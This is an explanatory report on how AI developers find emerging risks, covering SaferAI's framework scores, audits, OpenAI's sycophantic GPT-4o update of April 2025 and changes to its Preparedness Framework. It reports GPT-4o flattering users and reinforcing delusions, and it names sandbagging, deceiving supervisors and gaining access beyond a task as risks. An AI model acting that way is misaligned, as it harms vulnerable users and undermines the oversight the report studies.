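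Under its written framework, if a model proved able to carry out one of these threat scenarios from start to finish, Meta would hold workshops with experts, including outsiders "where relevant", to look for other catastrophic outcomes and new routes to the known ones. Meta would then design tests for whatever they found, and might add "entirely new risk domains".

The process started rather late, however. If testers had noticed that a model was good at persuading patients to ignore their doctors, this would not have triggered a workshop, because Meta's scenarios at the time covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Stelling and colleagues likewise criticise the trigger as a high bar that could miss harmful abilities at lower levels. Meta wrote that it also ran such exercises as part of its general approach and that the format might vary, but it did not say how often it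 ran them, so staff would have found it hard to argue that a workshop was overdue.

New risks also had to meet four conditions before they fell under the framework. Meta had to be able to describe a plausible path to the harm and simulate part of it. The harm also had to be catastrophic, impossible to achieve with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These conditions are sensible for deciding which risks deserve expensive tests, but a weak signal will usually fail the first because nobody yet understands what harm it could lead to. A harm that builds up slowly, such as people coming to depend on a chatbot for company, could fail the last. A company with such conditions needs to track the risks that fail them somewhere else.

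Meta has since replaced this framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta presented the new version in April 2026 as a significant and more rigorous update. The assessors had found no mention of loss of control in the old framework, so Meta's list has grown. However, other developers already listed loss of control, so Meta was not identifying a new risk. The workshop procedure and Meta's scores relate to the old framework, so neither can be taken as a description of what Meta promises now.

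### Monitoring, interviews and surveys

Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, was the only other company to score 50% for finding new risks after release. It promised "continuous monitoring" to identify risks, mostly security weaknesses, but scored 0% for adding what it found to its risk models. In the bank and booking service example, the equivalent would be a support team that notices the wrong dates at a company with no procedure for changing how it releases updates.

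The assessors were somewhat inconsistent about Cohere. They gave it the same 50% as Meta, but they write in their discussion that only Meta commits to scanning for new risks after release. The difference between one score and the next is probably best treated as approximate.

Cohere also explained that it left out radiological and nuclear risks, and the risk of AI acting or copying itself autonomously, because it considered the research on them methodologically immature. That is a reasonable objection to alarming claims with little evidence, but evidence about an emerging risk is nearly always immature, so a company that waits for established methods will tend to add risks late. It would help to state in advance what evidence would be enough to add a risk, which Cohere did not do.

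NVIDIA, which makes most of its money from chips but also develops models, promised to interview its engineering teams about "early warning signs of risks". This may be the most interesting idea in the twelve documents, because engineers see odd behaviour that never gets reported in a launch paper, and an interviewer can ask about it before anyone has decided that it matters. Yet Stelling and colleagues counted the interviews mainly as evidence of a good risk culture, for which NVIDIA scored 75%, and as a way of challenging management. NVIDIA scored only 10% for finding new risks after release and 0% for adding them to its risk models, so engineers might not know what happens to the information they give in interviews.

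xAI wrote that it might survey employees for their views on important future developments in AI. A survey can reach people who would never approach a committee, and repeated surveys could show whether a worry is spreading. But xAI did not commit itself to holding one. Its plan to observe how people use its models seems to apply only to risks of the kind already in the framework. xAI had also weakened several other promises between its February and August 2025 versions by changing "would" to "may".

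These assessments, too, apply only to the versions that SaferAI scored. In February 2026, Anthropic also replaced its scored version, which had received the highest overall score. The new version drops the company's promise to pause development regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic published its reasons for that change at length, whereas, according to the assessors, xAI and Google DeepMind weakened parts of their frameworks without a clear justification.

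### Duties in Europe and California

Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* have firmer duties. They must look for risks beyond the default four and submit a framework to the EU's AI Office. A framework with no process for finding unlisted risks would therefore seem to fall short of the Code.

The Code also covers responsibility in its eighth commitment, which Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. A signatory must define, allocate and document who is responsible for assessing whether its risk management works, including its process for identifying risks. The results go to the board or an equivalent body, which is responsible for oversight. The company decides who carries out the assessment, and could use its own auditors, an outside firm or both.

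Stelling and colleagues report that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risk, including the risk from models they use only internally. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

The threat of a fine may encourage companies to keep their promises but discourage them from making precise ones. If a company promises a workshop on unknown risks every quarter and holds only three in a year, an official can point to the broken promise, but a company that writes that it "may hold workshops as appropriate" can hardly be in breach. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments can create legal exposure, but they consider this part of the accountability that frameworks are meant to provide.

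A company could limit its exposure by promising a procedure rather than a result, since nobody can guarantee to discover the next danger. It can promise that certain people will meet on certain dates, look at certain records, and write down why they pursued or dismissed each signal. An inspector could check all of this even if those people never discovered anything.

### Open-ended red teaming

One proposal for filling the gap, from the framework by Campos and colleagues, is to make open-ended red teaming a fixed step before release. Stelling and colleagues turned this proposal into the criterion on which no developer scored above 10%. An internal and an external team would both look for unknown risks in each new advanced model. The company would have to justify the time, access and expertise it gave them, so a brief test by a couple of employees would not meet the standard.

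Such testers would see the model's behaviour before anyone had sorted it into categories, whereas a release committee mostly sees results from tests designed for known dangers. The assessors give the example of a model that can suddenly take in much more text at once. It may then be able to do new tasks, which can change a familiar risk without creating a new category. Tests designed for the previous model might miss the change.

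Companies should also follow up on surprising findings. If testers saw a model pursuing useful intermediate goals of its own, such as gaining more access than its task required, the company would probably have to revise several risk models, because this behaviour could increase the risk of both cyberattacks and loss of control. Yet no company scored above 10% for having a way to update its risk models with red-team findings.

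One objection is that testers can only find the problems they think to test for. NeurIPS researchers often overlooked harms from their own work, and red-teamers may be no better at imagining harms. It is also unclear when testers should stop. If they find nothing in three weeks, the model might be harmless, or they might have looked in the wrong places.

This is a good reason not to treat open-ended red teaming as a test that a model can pass. Finding no harms is weak evidence of safety, but any harm the team finds is informative, however they found it. Using testers with different backgrounds should help, as should recording what they tried so that the next team can try something else. The company still has to decide how much time to spend on the search, without knowing how many harms remain.

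### A central risk function

Another proposal is a central risk function, a team that coordinates all of a company's work on risk. The median score for having one was 0%. NVIDIA scored 50% because it mentioned risk management teams that have authority to intervene, though it did not specify their roles. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 25% for a working group, and Magic, a small developer of AI for programming, scored 10% for an internal evaluation team.

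Some companies have related bodies. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who oversees its framework, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises its leaders on the categories of risk the company already tracks. G42 has a management committee made up of senior executives for responsible AI, technology risk and law. The assessors scored all three companies highly for these arrangements but gave them 0% for a central function, because an officer or a committee does not necessarily coordinate everyday work on risk across the company.

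A central team could compare reports that a release committee would never see together. In the invented case of the bank and the booking service, a team that received both reports within the hour could have suspected the shared model. Campos and colleagues' approach includes a risk register, a continuously updated document that lists each identified risk with its owner, level and planned action. If the owner field stays blank for a month, the central team knows there is a problem, even if it doesn't yet understand the risk.

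But a register can easily turn into another fixed list. Staff may spend their time updating the risks already on it, especially if senior managers ask every quarter how many have gone from red to green. The team could also give product managers an excuse to care less about risk, since it would appear to be someone else's job. Critics of the three-lines model made a similar complaint about adding layers of responsibility.

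A company could reduce the first problem by keeping a separate section for signals that nobody understands yet, and by leaving it out of the quarterly targets. The second problem is harder. The central team might take on each risk that has no owner, but then it would be managing risks as well as overseeing how others manage them. Stelling and colleagues want an executive risk officer to run the process without owning the risks, so that the officer stays independent. The central team could likewise avoid owning risks. It would have to find an owner for each one by a set date and, if nobody accepts it, ask an executive to assign it.

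### Internal audit

Schuett argued for internal audit at AI developers in 2023, and Gomez and colleagues have since examined how companies could set it up. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because it places its framework under its existing internal audit. It is unclear whether the auditors examine the AI risks or only check that staff follow procedure.

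Gomez and colleagues distinguish three levels at which auditors could work. The levels differ in how long the results stay useful and how disruptive the audits are.

| Level | What auditors examine | How quickly results go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, and whether tests and safeguards work | Quickly | High; an audit may hold up a release |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring and response to incidents | At a moderate pace | Medium |
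| Governance | Who decides, who oversees them, and how concerns reach them | Slowly | Low |

Major model releases come roughly every 110 days, according to the cited figures, so an auditor who tested models once a year would miss about two releases out of three. An annual check of how staff pass on concerns would stay useful for longer, since companies change their reporting lines less often than their models. Auditors could also carry out quick reviews after an incident.

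Auditors' main advantage over a release committee is that, with enough access, they can look beyond summaries by interviewing staff, reading incident records and inspecting logs. They could take twenty unusual reports from the past year and trace who read each one, who decided what it meant, and whether anything changed. They could also check whether the company's logs would capture unexpected behaviour. If the system records only attempts to get help with weapons, staff will have no logs to examine when users complain about something else.

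Giving auditors more technical information helps them judge the controls, but it also increases the number of people who could leak it. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a team with an internal head of audit and outside specialists, which lets the company give people different levels of access while keeping some independence. For emerging risks, the outsiders may have the further advantage of not sharing the company's assumptions.

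Auditors normally compare what a company does with an existing standard, so they may miss emerging risks, which no standard covers yet. In the version of its framework that SaferAI scored, Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year, but the reviewers were to check only whether the company had followed its procedures. G42's internal auditors likewise verify compliance with its policy. If a framework doesn't promise a search for unknown risks, a company that never searches for them will pass such a review.

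Auditing the search is a partial answer, because auditors can do it even when they know nothing about the danger. For example, if a developer requires someone to assess every unexplained report within two weeks and record the reasons for closing it, auditors can check whether this happened without understanding why a chatbot has started giving strange advice.

Gomez and colleagues also recommend planning audits around the organisation's most important risks rather than visiting each department in turn. This gives auditors a chance to ask what is missing. But if they base the plan on the company's own list, they will miss the same risks the list does. Auditors could also look for new risks themselves, as Schuett suggested, but that would take specialists in AI safety, who are scarce and may already be needed for the company's tests.

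None of this has a track record at AI developers. Gomez and colleagues reason from auditing standards and other literature, and they did not test their designs at a company. Auditors seem more likely to discover that nobody is looking for new risks than to discover the risks themselves. That finding would still be useful to a board, which might otherwise take a long run of clean launch reports as a sign that someone had looked.

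## OpenAI's release review and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users complained immediately, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it, and some of its testers had sensed that something was wrong.

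OpenAI published two explanations of what went wrong with the update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which appeared within days, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term user feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, describes the training and the review in detail. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), in The New York Times, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. OpenAI had a reputation to protect and the employees may have had their own views on who was to blame, so the points on which these accounts agree are the most reliable.

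### What changed in training

In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, OpenAI's software rates them on several measures called reward signals, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. In the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave the model more recent data.

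Each change had looked useful when staff tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In a hypothetical example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval counts for 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. Either of two training changes, made alone, raises that share to 30%, and the honest answer still wins, by 0.71 to 0.69. Together they raise it to 40%, and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

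### The checks before release

Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the few that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tried these on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to different versions. Staff called the winning version "HH".

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on prepared sets of questions | Generally good |
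| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, and answers about subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B test | Thumbs up or down, preferences between answers, and how people used the model | Users liked it |
| Hands-on testing | Whether the model's manner seemed helpful and respectful | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |

The safety tests mostly assumed a user with bad intentions, such as someone who wants help with an attack. But a sycophantic model can harm a well-meaning user, for example by praising a foolish plan. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination (confidently stating false things) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a release. It checked only its most advanced models for severe risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. These checks no longer covered persuasion, which OpenAI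 had dropped from its tracked categories in April 2025.

Testers could have looked for new risks through red teaming, but OpenAI reserved it for the most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product. OpenAI expected the April update to be fairly subtle, so the update probably did not qualify.

The A/B test had a different weakness. OpenAI had relied partly on users' thumbs-up ratings both to train the update and to judge it. If people tend to approve of flattery, the same bias affects both steps, so a good test result is poor evidence that the training went well. The test also measured behaviour over a short period. It could show that someone came back the next day, but was unlikely to show that they had quarrelled with a relative on the chatbot's advice.

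### The testers' impression

OpenAI's hands-on testers spend considerable time talking to each new model before its release. This review, which the company informally calls a "vibe check", is meant to catch problems that automated tests and user trials miss. It partly worked for the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

OpenAI describes a less specific warning than Hill and Valentino-DeVries do. According to OpenAI, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team thought HH "felt off", and three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true, because the team could have discussed sycophancy on Slack without formally objecting to the release.

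OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a subjective impression, and it chose to release the update. Four employees told the Times that users in the trial had been more likely to return to HH daily, which had become an important measure of success for the product team. In its own account, OpenAI says that it released the update because of the positive signals from users and that this was the wrong decision.

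Whether to release the update despite the testers' doubts was a harder choice than it looks now. Testers may have had vague doubts about many updates that turned out to be harmless, and a company that stopped for every such doubt would release very little. But OpenAI used hands-on tests because its other checks had gaps. If good scores on those checks always outweigh the testers' impressions, testers' doubts can affect a release only when the other checks also find problems.

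### Why there was no test

Sycophancy was already a known risk. A researcher had described it in 2021, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discouraged it. The company was researching related issues, such as chatbots that mirror their users, but had not made any of this research part of its release process. According to the Times, employees were also working on sycophancy tests but had not finished them.

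Sycophancy falls somewhere between a listed risk and an emerging one. OpenAI had a rule against it but didn't test for it before release, and no one had to show that a new model complied. A company with such a rule can easily believe, wrongly, that it has the problem covered.

OpenAI's testers noticed something odd about the model's manner, which was the first step from a weak signal to a changed rule. Accounts differ on whether they completed the second step, working out what the oddness meant. If they talked only about tone, nobody had done so. If they had identified sycophancy, the warning failed at the third step, where someone has to take responsibility for it. The testers could advise, but they had no agreed way to delay the release over their concerns. OpenAI took the fourth step only after the release, when it added tests for sycophancy.

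Monitoring after release worked much faster. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, and by Sunday users' reactions and internal data had made it clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about a day. Sycophancy on this scale was easy to notice and mock, so users complained loudly. User reports may miss a harm such as gradual dependence on a chatbot, because the people affected may have no complaint.

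### Users in distress

A month before the update, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had, or was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked a few senior colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the Times that the emails alerted the company to the new behaviour.

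OpenAI's investigations team had access to relevant data and could have looked for similar conversations. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and material about child sexual exploitation, not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. As a result, the company did not know how many such conversations there were.

People inside OpenAI had worried about vulnerable users for years. In 2020, another company used OpenAI's technology for Replika, an app that offers artificial companions, and some users became very attached to them. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about suicide and eating disorders, and sometimes got detailed and disturbing guidance. Some staff wanted to stop supplying Replika, while others thought adults should be free to choose. The two companies eventually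 stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content", a rule that covered sexual content but not emotional dependence on chatbots.

OpenAI first studied its own users' emotional attachment in autumn 2024, with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. They had expected its humanlike voice to matter, but it made no difference. The people who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not show that heavy use caused those outcomes, since lonely or unhappy people may use a chatbot more.

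The safety researchers suggested encouraging people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and that three employees said some colleagues found the study too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI did not adopt the idea for months. The doubts may have been fair, but a break reminder is easy to add and remove, so it did not need especially strong evidence. Apparently no one was obliged to respond to the researchers' finding or their proposed remedy.

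Meanwhile, some users came to serious harm. The Times found nearly 50 cases in which people had a mental health crisis while using ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. These cases cannot show how often the chatbot was to blame, but in some of them it clearly reinforced delusions or gave dangerous information.

### The figures of October 2025

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users were affected and compared its latest version of GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, with older models.

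| Problem | Active users showing possible signs in a given week | Acceptable answers in OpenAI's automated test, August and October versions of GPT-5 | Reduction in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27%, then 92% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77%, then 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 50%, then 97% | 42% |

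ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. Some people appear in more than one group. The figures don't measure how many were unwell before they used ChatGPT.

Small detector errors can also greatly distort estimates of such rare events. Suppose 70 out of 100,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the company's detector finds 56 of them but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the other users, or about 100 people. Unless the company corrected for these errors, it would count about 156 people, more than twice the true number. This example is invented, but OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own numbers.

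The improvement looks much larger in the automated test than in the clinicians' judgement. For emotional reliance, unacceptable answers fell from 50% to 3% in the automated test, whereas clinicians found a 42% reduction. The two comparisons used different older models and, it seems, different conversations, so there is no reason to expect matching results. The clinicians' smaller figure is the more cautious one to quote, because OpenAI defined what counted as a good answer and built the automated test itself. However, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

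### What OpenAI changed

After withdrawing the April update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as possible reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only an impression and user trials look good. It also promised to give hands-on tests more weight, let volunteers try some models early, add tests for sycophancy, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to the standard safety tests for future models. It also began searching conversations for discussion of suicide and self-harm.

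The promise about blocking comes closest to fixing what went wrong in the April 2025 decision, but OpenAI did not say how many testers must object, who weighs their objection against a good user trial, or what happens if that person disagrees with the testers.

OpenAI also set up an outside panel, which it introduced in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the panel had eight members at first and repeats a criticism by the news site Ars Technica that none specialised in suicide prevention. Like the hands-on testers, the council can only advise.

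| Question | Hands-on testers, April 2025 | Expert council |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Judge the manner of each new model | Advise on healthy use of AI and pose questions |
| Protected time | Considerable time before each launch, but none described for looking further ahead | Recurring meetings |
| Models and data | The unreleased model | Briefings and discussions with staff |
| Decision rights | None described | None; OpenAI remains responsible for decisions |
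| Reporting | Their views informed the launch decision | Advises OpenAI's teams |

Within hours of the council's introduction, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says the council's members unanimously opposed the plan when OpenAI briefed them on it in January 2026, partly because they feared emotional dependence. It adds that OpenAI had already told them it intended to go ahead.

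In March OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing the Financial Times, attributes the decision to opposition from all three groups. The company also had trouble telling teenagers from adults. The council may have contributed to the decision, but its unanimous advice in January was not enough by itself. It would probably have had more influence if OpenAI had consulted it before announcing the feature.

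### Evidence from 2026

Newer models seem less sycophantic. OpenAI reported that the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% with GPT-5, according to Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking*. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* describes a study with researchers from City University of New York and King's College London, in which GPT-5.2 was much safer than GPT-4o. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce found that the later GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

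The company Mpathic tested six major models, including one of OpenAI's, in conversations about suicide and eating disorders. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous signs. In February 2026, OpenAI announced tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, in which a danger may emerge only gradually.

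This evidence concerns risks that OpenAI now tests for. It gives little indication of whether the release review would catch the next unfamiliar risk, or whether anyone would stop a release because of it.

An update in late October 2026 partly shows how OpenAI now weighs such results. The company changed GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026), OpenAI's own report showed that the updated model made more factual errors on all six measures than the version released earlier that month. The score on the company's mental health test fell from 51.73 to 48.68. The new score has a standard error of about 0.97. If the old score had a similar standard error, the drop is a little over twice the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to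 chance.

OpenAI released the update anyway. In 2025 it had named hallucination and reliability among the faults that could block a launch, but it had not promised to block every launch that showed a decline. The new version still made fewer factual errors than the model of August 2026, and less flattery may be worth a small loss elsewhere. But OpenAI's announcement contained no comparative results on flattery, so outsiders cannot judge whether flattery fell enough to justify the loss. The company did have tests for mental health this time, and it published the bad results.

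### An ordinary testing gap?

Perhaps none of this is much evidence about how OpenAI is organised. No review catches everything, and software companies often release a faulty update, withdraw it and add a test so that the fault does not return. OpenAI withdrew this update within days, explained it in unusual detail and added the missing test. Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's second account to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the case, attributed the behaviour to lapses in quality control.

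For the April update alone, this reading is at least partly right, since a good sycophancy test might well have given the testers the evidence they lacked. But OpenAI's existing tests for hallucination and deception rarely stopped a launch, so a poor sycophancy score might also have been tracked without stopping the update. OpenAI seems to have accepted this, because it promised to change how it makes launch decisions as well as what it tests.

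Withdrawing the update also did not fully fix the problem, because the late-March version that OpenAI restored was itself too sycophantic by Altman's own account. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept that version because it did not want to lose gains in maths, science and coding. In August 2025 OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o altogether, but brought it back for paying customers after protests, as The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* recounts. It retired the model in February 2026. People briefed on the decision told The Wall Street Journal that one reason was that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain, according to the Journal's article, carried by Mint as *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved*.

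The rival reading explains emotional reliance much less well. Staff had raised the danger in 2020, researchers had measured it by March 2025, and executives had received letters from affected users, yet OpenAI added it to its standard tests only in October 2025. The test was missing because nobody had to turn the research into a condition for release. Commercial pressure also continued. That October, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and circulated a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

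How much blame the launch decision deserves depends partly on how often the testers had been uneasy before. Ignoring them was an understandable mistake if they had called ten earlier updates slightly off and all ten had turned out well, but their doubts deserved far more weight if they rarely objected. OpenAI could learn how well its testers' doubts predict problems by recording what they think of each model before launch and comparing it with what users report a month later.

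## OpenAI's Preparedness team, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI handled the most severe risks from its models separately from everyday problems such as flattery. In October 2023 it announced a Preparedness team to test its most advanced models for catastrophic risks and forecast what later models might be able to do. This one team would cover every risk area, from biological weapons to cyberattacks, and soon also had to look for risks nobody had listed. By August 2026 each area had its own leader, and the Financial Times and OpenAI disagreed about whether the team still existed.

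### What OpenAI promised in 2023

In its announcement, OpenAI named four kinds of risk for the team to work on: persuasion tailored to the individual; cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and AI systems that copy themselves and adapt without human help. Aleksander Mądry would lead the team. OpenAI also opened a competition for ideas about "less obvious areas of concern", though it did not yet promise a permanent search for other kinds of risk. Up to ten winners would each get $25,000 in credits for using its models.

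The competition drew hundreds of entries, which OpenAI judged on technical rigour, originality, clarity and the scale of the possible damage. One winner looked at how AI might help someone interfere with a patient's medicine doses, and another at how it might help provoke a financial crisis. But about 70% of entrants stressed persuasion, which was already on OpenAI's list. An open call can evidently draw many entries about a familiar danger, and somebody still has to turn the unusual ones into tests. None of the published winning ideas later became its own tracked category, although some, such as ransomware attacks, fit under cybersecurity.

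OpenAI made a firmer promise in December, in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). It conceded that its list of risk categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and committed to a dedicated workstream for "unknown unknowns", meaning kinds of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified. The Preparedness team had to watch for them and argue for adding them to the framework. When SaferAI later scored twelve companies' newer frameworks, its assessors found almost no commitments of this kind.

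OpenAI was less specific about how the team would search. It planned to follow research and watch for misuse of its released models. The speaker in the talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI* argues that even very smart people in a room will never think of some unknown dangers, and that a company notices them only once many people use its models. This is probably true of some dangers, but waiting for widespread use is an uncomfortable way to learn about catastrophic ones. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said that the team relied for much of its monitoring on the company's platform safety teams, which watched how people used the models and passed on what they learned. If those teams searched mainly for known kinds of abuse, as OpenAI's investigators did when distressed users began writing to the company, the Preparedness team might never hear about anything else.

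The 2023 framework also included a sample scorecard with a row for unknown unknowns, which had placeholder ratings of "low" before and after safeguards. OpenAI supplied sample tests for the four named categories but none for this row, and it is hard to see what test could justify a low rating for a risk nobody has identified. The row would have been more useful as a record of when the team last searched, where it looked and what it could not explain.

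### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI gave each tracked category four levels: low, medium, high and critical. For persuasion, a model at the low level could write text about as convincing as a poor article, while one at the critical level could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. The team would rate each model with and without safeguards. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards, and would develop it further only if it scored high or lower.

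The Preparedness team would send a monthly report to company leaders, the board and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), whose members came from across the company. The SAG would judge the evidence and recommend what to do, but it could not block a decision. The chief executive, or someone he designated, would decide, and the board could reverse the decision. Leaders appointed the SAG's members, usually for a year, and could also make decisions without consulting the group.

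The board added a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to advise it on critical safety and security decisions, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model* reports. Under the next version of the framework, the committee could review leaders' decisions, and the board could still reverse them.

OpenAI illustrated the process with an imagined case. The Preparedness team discovers a much better way of prompting a model and calculates that a model still in training will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months. It asks the SAG for an urgent review. The company then stops training until it has suitable safeguards. Staff need time to improve security, so a warning that comes only once the model is finished may be too late.

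A proposal for a new category would follow the same route from the team to the SAG and the company's leaders. The team had to submit the new wording with evidence for and against it. Requiring evidence against a proposal guards well against pet worries, but a weak signal rarely gives the team enough to define four levels of severity. The monthly report was a better place for a half-formed concern because the team would send it whether or not a launch was approaching.

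### The 2025 version

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced these rules. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a capability becomes a tracked category only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: it is possible to describe how the capability would lead to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
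4. Net new: nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 or so and without advanced AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or there would be no feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI drew partly on Meta's conditions for these criteria, and they have the same drawback for weak signals and slow harms.

The second criterion is sensible for a rule that can delay a release, because without a test nobody can tell whether a model has reached the threshold. But it means OpenAI can track a risk only after somebody has worked out how to measure it. The company created "research categories" for risks that fail the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. It promised to study how such harms could occur, develop tests with outside experts and publish summaries where feasible. The SAG would receive periodic reviews and decide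 whether to recommend a change to the rules.

There were five research categories at first. Two of them, autonomous replication and nuclear or radiological threats, had been part of tracked categories in 2023. A third, long-range autonomy, covers models that can carry out a long series of actions without direction. The other two are sandbagging, in which a model behaves differently in a safety test than in real use, and undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or programs that supervise the model.

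Research categories are useful because a risk can have a name and some research behind it before anyone can set a threshold for it. One example is sandbagging, where a model hides what it can do. Sandbagging makes tests for biological weapons and cyberattack capabilities less reliable, even if nobody can yet measure it well.

However, somebody still has to think of each research category, and the 2025 version has no workstream for unknown unknowns. OpenAI instead describes a "holistic" risk assessment that uses its own research and advice from academics, industry bodies and the US government. It also dropped the monthly report. The 2025 version lists duties for the SAG, the company's leaders and the board's committee, but none for the Preparedness team by name. Most of the reports the SAG now receives are about models nearing release, so a concern that isn't about a particular model may have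 to wait for a periodic review.

OpenAI also gave less priority to safety drills, which it had promised in 2023 to hold at least once a year. It preferred to test its safeguards continuously through red teaming. Unlike red teaming, which can show that a safeguard fails, a drill can show whether staff know whom to call when one does.

Reactions to the new version were mixed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a tentative early assessment, says the structure is more sensible and welcomes the attention to misaligned models inside the company, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. But it calls the framework a weak commitment because OpenAI did not specify how confident it must be that safeguards work. Fortune (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update but objected that the company no longer required safety tests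 of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose.

### Why persuasion left the list

OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories in 2025 and did not make it a research category. It argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions and that the risk did not fit the five criteria. It said it would continue to investigate influence operations, study the emotional effects of its models, and forbid the use of its products to manipulate political views.

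OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion failed to meet. It may have been the fifth, since when millions of people's beliefs change gradually, there is no obvious moment at which the harm occurs. That makes persuasion hard to fit into a system of thresholds, but it is little indication of how much damage persuasion could do.

OpenAI made this change in the same month as the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Keeping the category would probably not have prevented that mistake, because none of the sample tests of 2023 would have shown whether a model praised foolish plans. They measured whether a model could, for example, raise donations or get employees to run dangerous code. The closest test measured whether a digital "friend" could change someone's political views over a long series of conversations.

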